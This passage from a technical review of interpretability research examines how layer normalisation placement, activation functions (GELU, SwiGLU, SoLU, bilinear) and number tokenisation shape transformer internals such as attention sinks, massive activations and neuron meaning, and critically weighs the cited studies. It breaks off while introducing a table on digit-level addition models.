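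Across many layers and several models, they estimate that the scale makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. They rightly treat this number as a rough indication. They limited each token's value to between 0% and 100%, which turns negative values into zero, so even pure noise around zero would give a positive average. Still, some of what looked like a backup system is a side effect of dividing by a smaller number.

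It is harder to say how far all this applies to the original GPT-2. Baroni and colleagues' experiment shows that a model can learn to do without normalisation, which is a weaker claim than their conclusion that normalisation cannot play a substantial role in language modelling. The original GPT-2 uses its final normalisation to regulate confidence. Freezing the scale during an analysis hides confidence neurons, although Heimersheim takes the success of the removal as evidence that freezing it probably hides nothing important.

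Fine-tuning changes the model in other ways too. The three confidence neurons in GPT-2 medium were already weaker in the control, which was fine-tuned but kept its normalisation. The control also lacked the extra penalty on varying scales, so a difference between it and the normalisation-free model could come from the penalty rather than the removal. Heimersheim left open whether explanations found in a normalisation-free model carry over to the original. Patching the "John and Mary" prompts gives some evidence that they do, because the patterns across layers were very similar in all three versions of GPT-2 small. This suggests that the information takes a similar route in each version, but not that the same heads carry it. Anyone using the simplified model to explain the original should repeat the key interventions on the original.

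### Subspaces that share a scale

The placement of normalisation inside the network raises a different problem. Many circuits need an attention head to use one kind of information and ignore the rest. For example, a previous-token head should use only position. Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024) argue in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* that pre-norm makes it difficult for heads to be this selective.

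Suppose the stream at some token is x = x_pos + x_type, where x_pos encodes the position and x_type the word. A matrix P can pick out the position exactly, so Px = x_pos. But under pre-norm the head receives the stream after division by its length:

P(x / |x|) = x_pos / |x_pos + x_type|

The word now affects the result through the length of x. If x_pos = (3, 0) and x_type = (0, 4), the head receives a position signal of 0.6. For a word with x_type = (0, 0), the same position gives 1.0. The signals stay separate only if |x| never changes. According to Menary and colleagues, this requires each kind of information to have a fixed length and be at right angles to the others, so that each occupies its own sphere. Applying normalisation after the query, key and value matrices, a variant they call QKV-norm, avoids the problem because P acts before normalisation, so the different kinds of information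 only need to be linearly independent.

A head that attends almost entirely to one token can tolerate small errors, but a large enough error can move most of its attention to another token. Say the top two attention scores are 100 and 95, which gives the first token over 99% of the attention. If interference shrinks the first key by 3% and stretches the second by 3%, the scores become 97 and 97.85, and the first token's share drops to about 30%. Menary and colleagues call this switch "circuit collapse". Rescaling the query alone can't cause it, because that multiplies all the scores by the same factor.

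They looked for signs of this in small transformers trained on addition problems. Consistent with the theory, 90% of the vectors that heads attended to under pre-norm had lengths within 20% of the median, while QKV-norm allowed a much wider spread. They then added random noise to the lengths of the queries and keys in the pre-norm model. At a noise level of 11%, 1% of the sharply focused attention patterns collapsed. Two variants of the model reached the same collapse rate with only 7.5% and 5.5% noise.

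The noise was artificial, however, and Menary and colleagues say they have not observed interference in a working circuit. Trained heads may have learned to handle the natural variation in length, but not independent noise. Heimersheim also notes that GPT-2's scale varies little between ordinary tokens, which would keep interference small there. QKV-norm was about as accurate as pre-norm on familiar problems (91.0% against 91.4%) and much less accurate on harder ones (46.8% against 66.7%). For now, the argument is a reason to check whether a head that seems to use only position really ignores everything else, especially on unusual inputs.

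### Reading the middle of a post-norm network

The placement of layer normalisation also affects whether some tools work. The logit lens applies the final normalisation and output matrix directly to the residual stream after a middle layer, to see what the model would predict at that point. This effectively sets the output of every later layer to zero, which is legitimate under pre-norm because a layer that adds nothing leaves the stream unchanged.

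Under post-norm, a layer that adds nothing still normalises the stream and multiplies each coordinate by a learned γ. After the tenth layer of a 15-layer network, ten such steps remain, two per layer. If γ is 0.8 for one coordinate and 1 for another at every step, the first shrinks to about a ninth of its size relative to the second (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). Skipping straight from the tenth layer to the output would therefore give the first coordinate far too much weight.

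Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, encountered this problem in Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine built on a 15-layer post-norm transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. They set the later attention and feed-forward outputs to zero but kept the later normalisations, recalculating the mean and scale each time. They also dropped the later learned shifts β, and the share of puzzles solved changed by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer as a result.

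The adapted lens gives sensible results, even though the middle layers rank moves almost independently of the final ranking, which could have meant that the lens was producing nonsense. Sandmann and colleagues had the layers play one another and rated them on the Elo scale used for chess players. Moves decoded from the input alone earned a rating of 351, the middle layers reached about 1,000, and the full network reached 2,268.

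The lens also showed that in many puzzles the right move ranks first at a middle layer, then loses to a quieter move in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles, and 57% of them involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the puzzles that the network solves. They suspected that the late layers favour safe play. To test this, they changed the activations near the end of the network so that it put less weight on the opponent's threats. The full network then solved 62% of the forgotten puzzles. It also solved 34% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the change does more than restore forgotten answers, but the higher rate on forgotten puzzles suggests that the lens had detected something real.

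Forgotten puzzles appear in other Leela networks too. Whether they depend on post-norm is unknown, because no pre-norm version of Leela exists to compare.

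## Attention sinks and massive activations under different normalisation

The normalisation-free GPT-2 models were first trained with normalisation. Training from scratch under a different normalisation scheme is a more thorough test. Researchers have done this for attention sinks and massive activations, two oddities that tend to occur together in large language models.

An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that draws a large share of a head's attention regardless of the token's meaning. MIT Han Lab, which coined the term, explains that a head's attention weights must sum to one, so the attention must go somewhere even when no token is useful. Models depend on these sinks, so discarding the oldest tokens of a long conversation to save memory makes the model produce gibberish. Always keeping the first four tokens prevents this.

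Massive activations are a few coordinates of the residual stream, typically fewer than ten, that are thousands of times larger than the rest. The usual definition requires an absolute value above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median for the layer, as quoted in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026). These activations behave like constants, in that replacing them with their average over many texts has little effect on the model, although setting them to zero badly damages it.

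### How a spike produces a sink

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the connection in Llama and Qwen models, which use pre-norm.

The spike starts in an early feed-forward block, which in Llama 2 7B is the one in the second layer. Before a SwiGLU block multiplies its two projections of the input x, it passes one of them through a smooth relative of ReLU. For the tokens that spike, this function leaves its input almost unchanged, so each output coordinate is a quadratic function of x. In a few coordinates, a single direction s dominates:

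output_k ≈ λ_k (s·x)²

Here λ_k is very large, and doubling s·x quadruples the output. The affected coordinates share nearly the same s, so they spike together in fixed proportions.

The first token lines up with s because it can attend only to itself. Attention therefore applies the same linear map to it in every text, and in trained models that map turns the token towards s. In the seven models Sun and colleagues checked, at least 98% of the vocabulary spiked when placed first. Full stops and line breaks can spike too, because they attend mostly to themselves in early heads.

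The residual stream then carries the spike through the middle layers, which add 100 to 1,000 times less to those coordinates. One or more late blocks cancel the spike by writing roughly the opposite values.

In between, every attention layer receives a normalised copy of the stream. Llama 2 7B has 4,096 coordinates, so RMSNorm scales each vector to a length of 64 before the learned scale is applied. Suppose one coordinate is 3,000 and the others are around 1. After normalisation, the spike is about 64 and the others are about 0.02. This removes almost everything specific to the token, so all tokens that spike end up with nearly the same vector. A head can learn to turn that vector into a key that scores highly with most queries, which makes the token a sink.

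### Retraining 7-billion-parameter models

To test which of these steps are necessary, Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing one part of the recipe at a time. They report training each model on 100 billion tokens, but the settings they list (5,000 steps of 2 million tokens) come to only 10 billion.

The table shows some of their results. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The sink ratio is the share of heads in which some token in the first half of a 64-token text receives more than 30% of the attention on average. A head that spread its attention evenly would give the first token about 7%.

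| Change from the baseline | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pre-norm, SwiGLU, weight decay 0.1) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich norm | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich norm, with input normalisation only on queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| GELU feed-forward blocks | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
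| Linear feed-forward blocks | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| Attention layers instead of feed-forward blocks | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Input-dependent gate on each attention channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Sandwich norm limits the spike because a normalised block output with a learned scale of 1 can add at most 64 to any coordinate, so a value of 520 needs contributions from several blocks. DynamicTanh squashes each coordinate separately, so a huge coordinate can't shrink the others and the near-constant vector doesn't form. Yet 61% of heads in the DynamicTanh model had a sink. Sun and colleagues found that the model still used the first token as a fixed reference point, but did not work out how.

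Sun and colleagues conclude that the spikes are an artefact of pre-norm and that sinks do not require them. The conference version, *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks*, calls pre-norm the key choice that lets the two occur together. This claim is slightly too broad, since ordinary sandwich norm keeps pre-norm's input normalisation and changes only what happens to the outputs. They did not report a post-norm model, which would have been another useful comparison. The spikes in two of the three altered models are still above 100, so "reduced" is safer than "removed".

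The feed-forward variants show that the quadratic amplifier isn't necessary either. A GELU block doesn't multiply two projections, but its largest activation was almost as big as SwiGLU's. With linear blocks or attention alone, large values built up gradually over many layers. The formula with s therefore describes how spikes form in SwiGLU models, but not in every model.

Removing weight decay more than tripled the spike, while the sink ratio fell. A bigger spike need not mean more sinks, because once normalisation has shrunk the other coordinates to about 0.02, further growth in the spike hardly changes the heads' input.

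The gated model lost most of its sinks and nearly all of its spike. Its gate lets each head reduce its own output depending on the input, so the result supports the idea that heads without a gate use sinks to produce almost no output.

The last row of the table is harder to interpret because the model's low sink ratio may partly come from testing it outside the range it was trained for. Sun and colleagues, who take the row as evidence that sinks help heads concentrate on nearby text, measured the ratio on 64-token texts. This model was never trained on predictions at such early positions.

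### One run per configuration

Sun and colleagues do not report results from a second seed for any configuration, and they give no error bars. This matters more if sinks vary a lot between training runs.

In very small models, the strength of attention sinks can vary widely between seeds. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, trained a model of about one million parameters on the same data with three seeds. The average share of attention on the first token was 0.455, 0.089 and 0.405. Adding a gate lowered the three-seed average from 0.316 to 0.261. That difference is far smaller than the spread between seeds, so they rightly called the comparison inconclusive. When they trained the ungated model to predict only the final answer instead of every token, the three values were 0.051, 0.046 and 0.050. The variation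 between seeds therefore depends on the training task as well as the architecture. These models trained for only 1,500 steps, and a 7-billion-parameter model may vary much less.

One model with many sinks and no activation above 520 is enough to show that sinks don't need activations in the thousands, and Sun and colleagues report three such models with altered normalisation. Comparing sink ratios requires more than one run of each design. The 1.3-point difference between pre-norm and sandwich norm doesn't show that sandwich norm has no effect, and the 15-point rise under DynamicTanh could be partly chance. Doubling the learning rate alone raised the baseline's sink ratio from 46.0% to 51.5%, while perplexity hardly changed.

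The evidence that sandwich norm reduces spike size is stronger. Training the baseline for twice as long reduced its largest activation to 1,848, still more than three times the sandwich-norm value. Kim and colleagues found that the residual stream grows more slowly under sandwich norm, which is consistent with smaller spikes. They trained each model with five seeds, but the spread they tabulate is for benchmark scores, not activations, and they did not measure sinks.

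A steady trend can partly make up for the lack of repeats. Sun and colleagues doubled the size of each attention head four times, from 8 to 128 dimensions, and the sink ratio rose each time, from 4.1% to 9.8%, 27.9%, 37.7% and 46.0%. If the order were random, five runs would have a 1 in 120 chance of rising every time. Sun and colleagues suggest that larger heads have more room to separate the sink's key from the others.

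### Clamping the spikes in finished models

Retraining can't show whether a particular finished model uses its spikes to produce its sinks. Li (2026) tested this in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* by fixing the three largest coordinates of the stream throughout the model, either at zero or at their layer's median. The table shows the average attention on the first token.

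| Model | Normalisation | Before clamping | After clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | RMSNorm | 0.675 | 0.049 |
| GPT-2 small | LayerNorm | 0.547 | 0.550 |
| Pythia-410m | LayerNorm | 0.640 | 0.713 |

Clamping the massive activations in Llama removed nearly all of the sink but hardly changed how much heads attended to the current or previous token. The sink survived in GPT-2 and Pythia. In all three models, clamping raised the loss from between 3.2 and 3.8 to between 8.3 and 14.1, while clamping three random coordinates added at most 0.18. The massive activations in GPT-2 and Pythia are therefore important for prediction, but not because they maintain the sink.

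All three models use pre-norm, so pre-norm doesn't guarantee that sinks depend on spikes. Li attributes the difference to Llama's combination of RMSNorm and rotary position encoding applied to all of each head's dimensions. This is a guess based on one model with both features, which is also about 20 times the size of Pythia-410m and has SwiGLU blocks. Li used only eight text sequences. Clamping three coordinates may also leave other signals that mark the first token, such as GPT-2's position vector, which its heads could detect directly.

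The order in which attention sinks and massive activations appear does not reliably show which causes the other. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces sinks to the layer where massive activations begin, partly because sinks consistently appear in later layers. Li also found that sinks appeared later in GPT-2 and Pythia, but these were the two models whose sinks survived clamping of the massive activations. In Llama, where the sinks did not survive clamping, both began at the same layer.

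Massive activations may instead help to make a sink harmless. A head that attends to the first token also copies that token's value vector to other positions. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (ICML 2026) argues that massive activations limit this copying. In its experiments, removing the sink token's value vector restored the sinks even with massive activations fully suppressed.

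### Which coordinates spike, and when

Different teams studying the same weights have found that the same coordinates spike. Sun et al. and Li both list 788, 1384 and 4062 for Llama-3-8B, and Li and McClendon et al. both list 130, 357 and 966 for Pythia-410m.

Retraining a model from a different seed changes which coordinates have the largest spikes. In two versions of Pythia-410m trained from other seeds, McClendon and colleagues found the three largest spikes at coordinates 110, 345 and 27, and at 424, 584 and 216, with no overlap between the sets. Across the models they studied, the seed also affected how many coordinates carry the sink, the layer where the spike begins and the position of the sink token.

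Each run settles early on which dimensions are largest. In the standard Pythia-410m, the three dimensions that were largest at the end of training had been the top three since about step 4,000 of 143,000. Their share of the sink token's squared length grew from 55% at step 16,000 to 99% at the end. At step 16,000, ablating one of them lowered attention to the sink by 0.004 to 0.015, while ablating all three lowered it by 0.08. Ablating them one at a time therefore understates their combined effect, as it does with redundant heads.

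McClendon and colleagues also explain the effect of weight decay. They continued training a 51-million-parameter model from near the peak, once with weight decay and once without. The typical size of activations fell with weight decay and kept rising without it. When they varied the strength of the decay, λ, the peak size of the largest activation was roughly proportional to λ^(−1/2), so a quarter of the decay gives about twice the peak. This would follow if the optimiser's effect on the relevant weights weakens as 1/m, where m is the size of the activation, while the opposing effect of weight decay grows as λm. The two balance when m² is proportional to 1/λ. They chose the 1/m term to fit the measurements, so the derivation doesn't independently predict the result. The direction of the effect matches the much larger spike that Sun and colleagues saw without weight decay.

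*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proposes that the sink comes first and leads training to favour such large values. Many later tokens attend to the sink token, so their gradients accumulate there during training. The gradient that passes back through a normalisation layer shrinks in proportion to the size of the vector being normalised, so a huge activation protects the token from large updates. McClendon and colleagues confirmed the shrinking by ablating large coordinates one at a time, but this result follows almost directly from the formula for normalisation and doesn't show that spikes arise because they protect the token. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in the 2026 paper, as described by McClendon and colleagues, in which weakening the gradients through the value vectors suppressed the spikes but left the sinks. Sinks could therefore encourage spikes during training,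 even if spikes maintain the sinks in a trained Llama model.

### What was general and what belonged to pre-norm

Attention sinks are more general than massive activations. Sun and colleagues found sinks under every normalisation scheme and feed-forward design they tried, but sinks became rare when attention heads had a gate or were very small, or when the training task changed.

Unusually large activations also occur outside pre-norm language models. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, found them in image classifiers, including ResNet18, a convolutional network without attention. In networks without residual connections, large values still arose early but mostly did not persist through later layers. The residual stream therefore seems to have a general role in carrying large activations through a network.

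Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, disagrees that massive activations are a removable artefact. Vemula trained models of 160 million and 290 million parameters with two residual streams, a working stream for intermediate work and a protected stream for the final prediction. A large outlier coordinate still appeared in the protected stream, which Vemula takes as evidence that the model needs it. But the protected stream is built up from copies of the working stream, and the outlier was on the same coordinate in both, so it may have been copied across. In the larger model, the outlier's average size was 7 times that of a typical coordinate, compared with 28 times in an ordinary transformer. Normalising the queries and keys reduced the ordinary transformer's outlier to about the same level with little change in perplexity, which favours Sun and colleagues' view.

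Spikes in the thousands were specific to pre-norm, as was the route by which normalisation turns them into a constant vector that heads can find. Llama-3-8B is the only pre-norm model in which clamping has confirmed that sinks depend on this route. The distinction matters for current models because Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 also normalise block outputs, according to *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025). A tool that located sinks by searching for activations above 1,000 would have found none in Sun and colleagues' sandwich-norm model, although nearly 45% of its heads had a sink.

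## Activation functions and the meaning of single neurons

An activation function acts on each entry of a vector separately, unlike normalisation, which acts on the whole vector at once. This is the main reason to expect single neurons to be meaningful.

Without an activation function, a feed-forward layer computes W₂W₁x, and its hidden vector could be rotated as freely as the residual stream, so its axes would be arbitrary. ReLU removes this freedom because its effect depends on the axes. It turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call such axes a privileged basis in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A privileged basis encourages features to align with the axes during training but doesn't guarantee that they will.

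In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) tested the cause in small autoencoders, networks that compress images and reconstruct them. Bird designed activation functions that apply tanh along chosen directions instead of the neuron axes. After training, the compressed vectors clustered around the chosen directions, though often only some of them, and not around the neuron axes. Bird trained without normalisation or Adam, the optimiser suspected of favouring certain axes in the residual stream, so neither can explain the result.

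*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that the neurons of two ReLU networks match, apart from their order and scale, if the networks agree up to a linear map and a shift in adjacent layers, the task is hard enough, and the networks really use their non-linearity. But only 1% to 5% of GPT-2's neurons have close counterparts across seeds, so real language models probably fail at least one of these conditions.

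### Two features in one number

Features may not line up with neurons because a layer can store more features than it has dimensions, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. The smallest case stores two inputs, neither of them negative, in one number:

h = x₁ − x₂

A linear readout returns (h, −h). For the input (1, 0), this gives (1, −1), which is correct for x₁ but wrong for x₂. Applying ReLU to both outputs corrects the error, giving (1, 0). The ReLU readout also recovers (0, 1), but it fails when both inputs are active, because (1, 1) gives h = 0 and the readout returns (0, 0).

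Whether superposition reduces error depends on how often both inputs are active at once. Suppose each input is active with probability p, independently of the other, and its value when active is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Storing both inputs and using the ReLU readout gives an expected squared error of p²/3. Storing only x₁ and always guessing the average for x₂ gives p/3 − p²/4. At p = 0.1 the errors are 0.003 and 0.031, so storing both is about nine times better. At p = 1 they are 0.33 and 0.08, so storing only x₁ is better. Superposition never helps with the linear readout, because the error is x₁² + x₂², the same as returning zero for both inputs.

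Elhage and colleagues found similar abrupt switches in trained toy networks, and mapped them in phase diagrams that show when a network drops a feature, makes it share a dimension with other features, or gives it a dimension of its own. In a comment published with the paper, Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that these diagrams looked quite different under other activation functions. Some functions seemed to produce more polysemantic neurons, which have several unrelated meanings. Sachan did not name the functions or give any numbers.

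### An activation function designed for readable neurons

In the same year, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to make neurons more readable by changing the activation function. GELU is close to z · sigmoid(1.7z). They replaced the sigmoid with a softmax over the whole layer:

SoLU(z) = z ⊙ softmax(z)

A vector concentrated on one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), stays almost the same, at about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). A vector spread over several neurons shrinks, so (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). This shrinking should discourage the model from spreading features across neurons.

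By itself, SoLU made models perform like ones 30% to 50% smaller. An extra layer normalisation after it recovered the loss, but also undid part of the design. The softmax divides every entry by the same total, and layer normalisation ignores overall scale, so

LayerNorm(SoLU(z)) = LayerNorm(z ⊙ exp(z))

A spread-out vector that SoLU has shrunk therefore grows back to full size before the next layer reads it.

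The researchers then judged 60 neurons from each of ten models, without knowing which model each came from. They counted a neuron as interpretable if, after a minute or two of reading, one rule seemed to explain at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% with GELU to about 60% with SoLU. In the 64-layer model, which had 50 billion parameters, it rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference that chance could easily produce with 60 neurons per group. A 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but no SoLU scored about halfway between the GELU and SoLU models, so part of the gain may not come from SoLU.

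One neuron seemed to respond to "left" and "right", mostly when they referred to parts of the body, but after the extra normalisation, many of its weaker activations were on unrelated text. In *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, Foote (2024) says that polysemanticity moved into other neurons and the normalisation step instead of disappearing.

Elhage and colleagues later warned that they had become more pessimistic about their measure, because a neuron can have one meaning when strongly active and several when weakly active. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) looked at the full range of activations and used sparse autoencoders to find features, rather than trying to train models with readable neurons.

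### Neurons that multiply two readings

Most findings about individual neurons come from GPT-2, which uses GELU. Many newer models use SwiGLU, which is gated, although *Training nGPT* (2026) notes that the Nemotron-3 architecture uses squared ReLU, which has no gate. In the table, x is the normalised residual stream, z = w·x is the single reading of an ungated neuron, and g = w_gate·x and u = w_in·x are the two readings of a gated one. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

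| Function | Neuron's activation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, z) | Zero or above |
| GELU | z · Φ(z) | About −0.17 or above |
| SwiGLU | g · sigmoid(g) · u | Any number |

A strongly active GELU neuron always adds its output vector to the residual stream, whereas a SwiGLU neuron can add or subtract it. With g = 2, for example, the activation is 5.28 when u = 3 and −5.28 when u = −3. With g = −1, the activation is −0.81 when u = 3 and 0.81 when u = −3.

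A label such as "promotes this word" can therefore be correct for only one sign of a neuron's activation. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe a neuron in OLMo-7B that promotes "when" if its activation is negative and suppresses it if positive. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, traced predictions in twelve public models and found that nearly half the components carrying a prediction in the gated models had negative activations.

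The sign of a gated neuron's activation is arbitrary, because reversing both w_in and w_out flips the activation but leaves the layer's output unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues' search for the highest correlation would therefore miss a perfect counterpart with the opposite sign, because its correlation would be −1. Searching for the highest absolute correlation would fix this.

Looking only at the strongest activations can also hide a gated neuron's clearest function. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) collected examples separately for each combination of signs of a neuron's two input readings. One OLMo neuron writes in the direction for "again", and the weights for both readings point in the opposite direction. When "again" is a likely next word, as after "once", both readings are negative, and their positive product adds a little more "again". These activations are much smaller than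 the neuron's largest ones, most of which fit no obvious pattern, so a tool that showed only the top examples would have missed them.

Some patterns across layers also differ between gated and ungated models. Gerstner and Schütze compared input and output weights in twelve gated models, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. In all twelve, neurons in the early-middle layers tended to strengthen a direction they read, while those in the last layers tended to weaken it. In GPT-2, which is ungated, the neurons that weaken their input direction are mostly in earlier layers. Gerstner and Schütze take this as a sign that gated models have a quite different internal structure. Gating may be the cause, but the comparison can't establish this because GPT-2 also differs from these models in size, training data and position encoding.

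Interpretability tools may need to match the model's activation function. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) describes sparse replacements for a feed-forward layer of Llama-3.2-3B. The replacements' error was almost ten times lower with a Swish gate, which the original layer also uses, than with ReLU or GELU.

Still, single neurons remain useful units in gated models. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between verbs such as "is" and "are". They mean-ablated every neuron outside a chosen set. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of the model's preference for the right verb, so the circuit was about as small as one built from SAE features. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the layer's output, after W₂, where no activation function acts on each coordinate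 separately. Circuits in those coordinates were about 100 times larger, as the symmetry argument implies. However, a small circuit doesn't show that each of its neurons has only one meaning.

### Bilinear layers

A bilinear layer keeps the multiplication but drops the Swish function, so its hidden vector is (Wx) ⊙ (Vx). *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) and *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) use this form to analyse a layer without interpreting its neurons one by one.

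Suppose a layer computes x₁² − x₂². One neuron can do this by multiplying x₁ + x₂ by x₁ − x₂. Two neurons can also do it, if one squares x₁, the other squares x₂ and their output weights are 1 and −1. The neurons differ but the function is the same, and in both cases it equals xᵀBx with

B = [1, 0; 0, −1]

The eigenvectors of B are the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), with eigenvalues 1 and −1. They depend only on the function, so they are the same for either set of neurons. Pearce and colleagues calculate such a matrix for any output direction and interpret its main eigenvectors. They find readable structure in toy tasks, image classifiers and language models.

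Analysing eigenvectors instead of single neurons could make findings less dependent on the seed. If two retrained models compute the same quadratic function with different neurons, their eigenvectors will agree once the residual streams are aligned, unless some eigenvalues are equal. SwiGLU layers aren't exactly quadratic, so the method only approximates them.

### Changing only the activation function

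The clearest way to learn what an activation function does is to retrain the same network with a different one. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (Smithline and Mascioli, 2026) did this for one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113, using five seeds and matching the number of parameters. On average, a neuron's strongest wave accounted for 0.34 of its activity in ordinary neurons and 0.17 in gated ones, although both kinds of network solved the task almost perfectly. Combinations of gated neurons still showed clean waves, and the researchers describe the structure as having rotated out of the individual neurons.

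The difference is less certain than it looks from the averages, because the standard deviation between seeds was 0.13 for ordinary neurons and 0.12 for gated ones. Rotation may not be the full explanation, because multiplying two waves of different frequencies produces waves at the sum and difference of those frequencies. A gated neuron can therefore contain several frequencies even if each of its readings contains only one.

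Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) found in *Revenge of Monosemanticity* that gating had almost the opposite effect. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons on artificial data from 25 clusters, each with its own rule for the answer. They called a neuron specialised if its weights pointed mostly along the directions relevant to one cluster. The last column gives the share of specialised neurons that got more than half their activation energy (mean squared activation) from the cluster they specialised in.

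| Activation function | Neurons in use | Specialised | Active mostly on own cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 16% | 66% |
| GELU | 431 | 78% | 46% |
| ReGLU (gated ReLU) | 406 | 44% | 96% |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 58% | 72% |

Multiplying the last two columns gives the share of neurons in use that pass both tests: about 10% for ReLU, 36% for GELU, 42% for ReGLU and 41% for SwiGLU. ReLU still has the most such neurons, about 400 compared with roughly 100 to 170 for each of the others. The ranking therefore depends on whether the goal is many readable neurons or few unreadable ones. These networks had far more neurons than clusters, so superposition was largely unnecessary.

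The choice of activation function can affect the algorithm a network learns as well as its individual neurons. Tolmachev and Engel (2025), in *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, found that recurrent networks with different activation functions learned different circuits for the same tasks and behaved differently on unfamiliar inputs. By contrast, Zhong and colleagues still found a switch between the clock and pizza algorithms when they changed the activation function from ReLU to GELU.

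Retraining can also show that a feature a trained model relies on isn't necessary in a model trained without it. In SwiGLU models, the output of the Swish gate grows without limit as its input rises. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) reports that suppressing these large values in trained SwiGLU models made the models perform worse. But small language models trained from scratch with a gate that falls again after a peak performed within about 0.1% of SwiGLU models.

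Oskin's comparison used a more realistic language model, GPT-2 small, retrained with GELU, ReLU, sigmoid and softplus (a smooth function that always rises). The aim was to predict from a neuron's weights which inputs would activate it most. For GELU neurons, the predictions worked for the few strongest inputs but were worse than chance further down the list. For sigmoid and softplus neurons, they worked throughout. One relevant difference is that GELU falls until z, the value passed to the function, reaches about −0.75 and only then rises, so a larger z doesn't always mean a larger activation. However, sigmoid and softplus neurons are never completely off, which makes them harder to edit without side effects. ReLU also made the inputs easier to read from the weights, but the model was less accurate.

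Oskin also trained the GELU version with eight seeds, changing both the initial weights and the data order. Three runs went badly, with perplexities of 21.6 to 39.5, compared with 19.0 to 19.7 for the other five. All three scored higher than every successful run on a measure of how well the weights reveal a neuron's inputs. A model can look more interpretable because it has learned less, so a comparison of activation functions needs to report performance as well as interpretability.

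No published study appears to compare the meaning of GELU and SwiGLU neurons in matched language models with billions of parameters. The SoLU experiment included models of up to 50 billion parameters, but it compared GELU with SoLU, which has not become standard, and used a measure its designers no longer trust. Sun and colleagues trained separate 7-billion-parameter models with GELU and SwiGLU, but studied their attention sinks and massive activations rather than what their neurons respond to.

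## Number representations under different tokenisers

Llama 3 has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999, while Gemma 2 splits numbers into single digits. Given "347 + 231 =", Llama 3 has to compute all three digits of 578 in a single step because it outputs the answer as one token. Gemma 2 outputs 5, then 7, then 8, so it can compute the 7 and the 8 in later steps.

Other model families differ in the same way. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen and the early Llama models among those that split numbers into digits. Newer Llama models and recent open GPT models have tokens for all numbers of up to three digits. An explanation of how one of these models adds numbers may therefore not hold for another.

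### Separating what a model reads from what it writes

An ordinary language model uses one tokeniser for both input and output, so comparing Llama 3 with Gemma 2 can't show whether the input or output tokenisation matters. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, avoided this problem by training small transformers only on three-digit addition. The models had 4 layers, about 3.4 million parameters and a vocabulary containing every number from 0 to 999. This vocabulary let the researchers write the inputs as either whole numbers or digits, and choose separately for the answer. They trained each of the four combinations with ten seeds under 18 training settings, for a total of 720 models.

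How a tokeniser splits numbers changes the feedback a model gets in training. A random guess at a three-digit answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right whether the model writes it as one token or as three separate digits. But a model that writes separate digits gets a training signal for each one, while a model that writes the number as a single token gets one signal that treats a near miss like any other wrong answer.

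The researchers also wrote every number backwards, so 347 + 231 = 578 became 743 + 132 = 875. They did this because, in normal order, carrying can make the first digit of the answer depend on the last digits of the inputs. For example, 347 + 252 = 599 but 347 + 253 = 600. In reversed order the units digit comes first, so a model can work out each digit without working out later ones first.

At the setting the researchers chose for their main comparison, models that output the answer digit by digit learned quickly and reliably, while those that output it as a whole number did not converge reliably, however the inputs were tokenised. The table shows the average accuracy of the five best checkpoints of each kind, and which digits of the answer a linear probe could decode from the residual stream at the "=" sign by the last layer.

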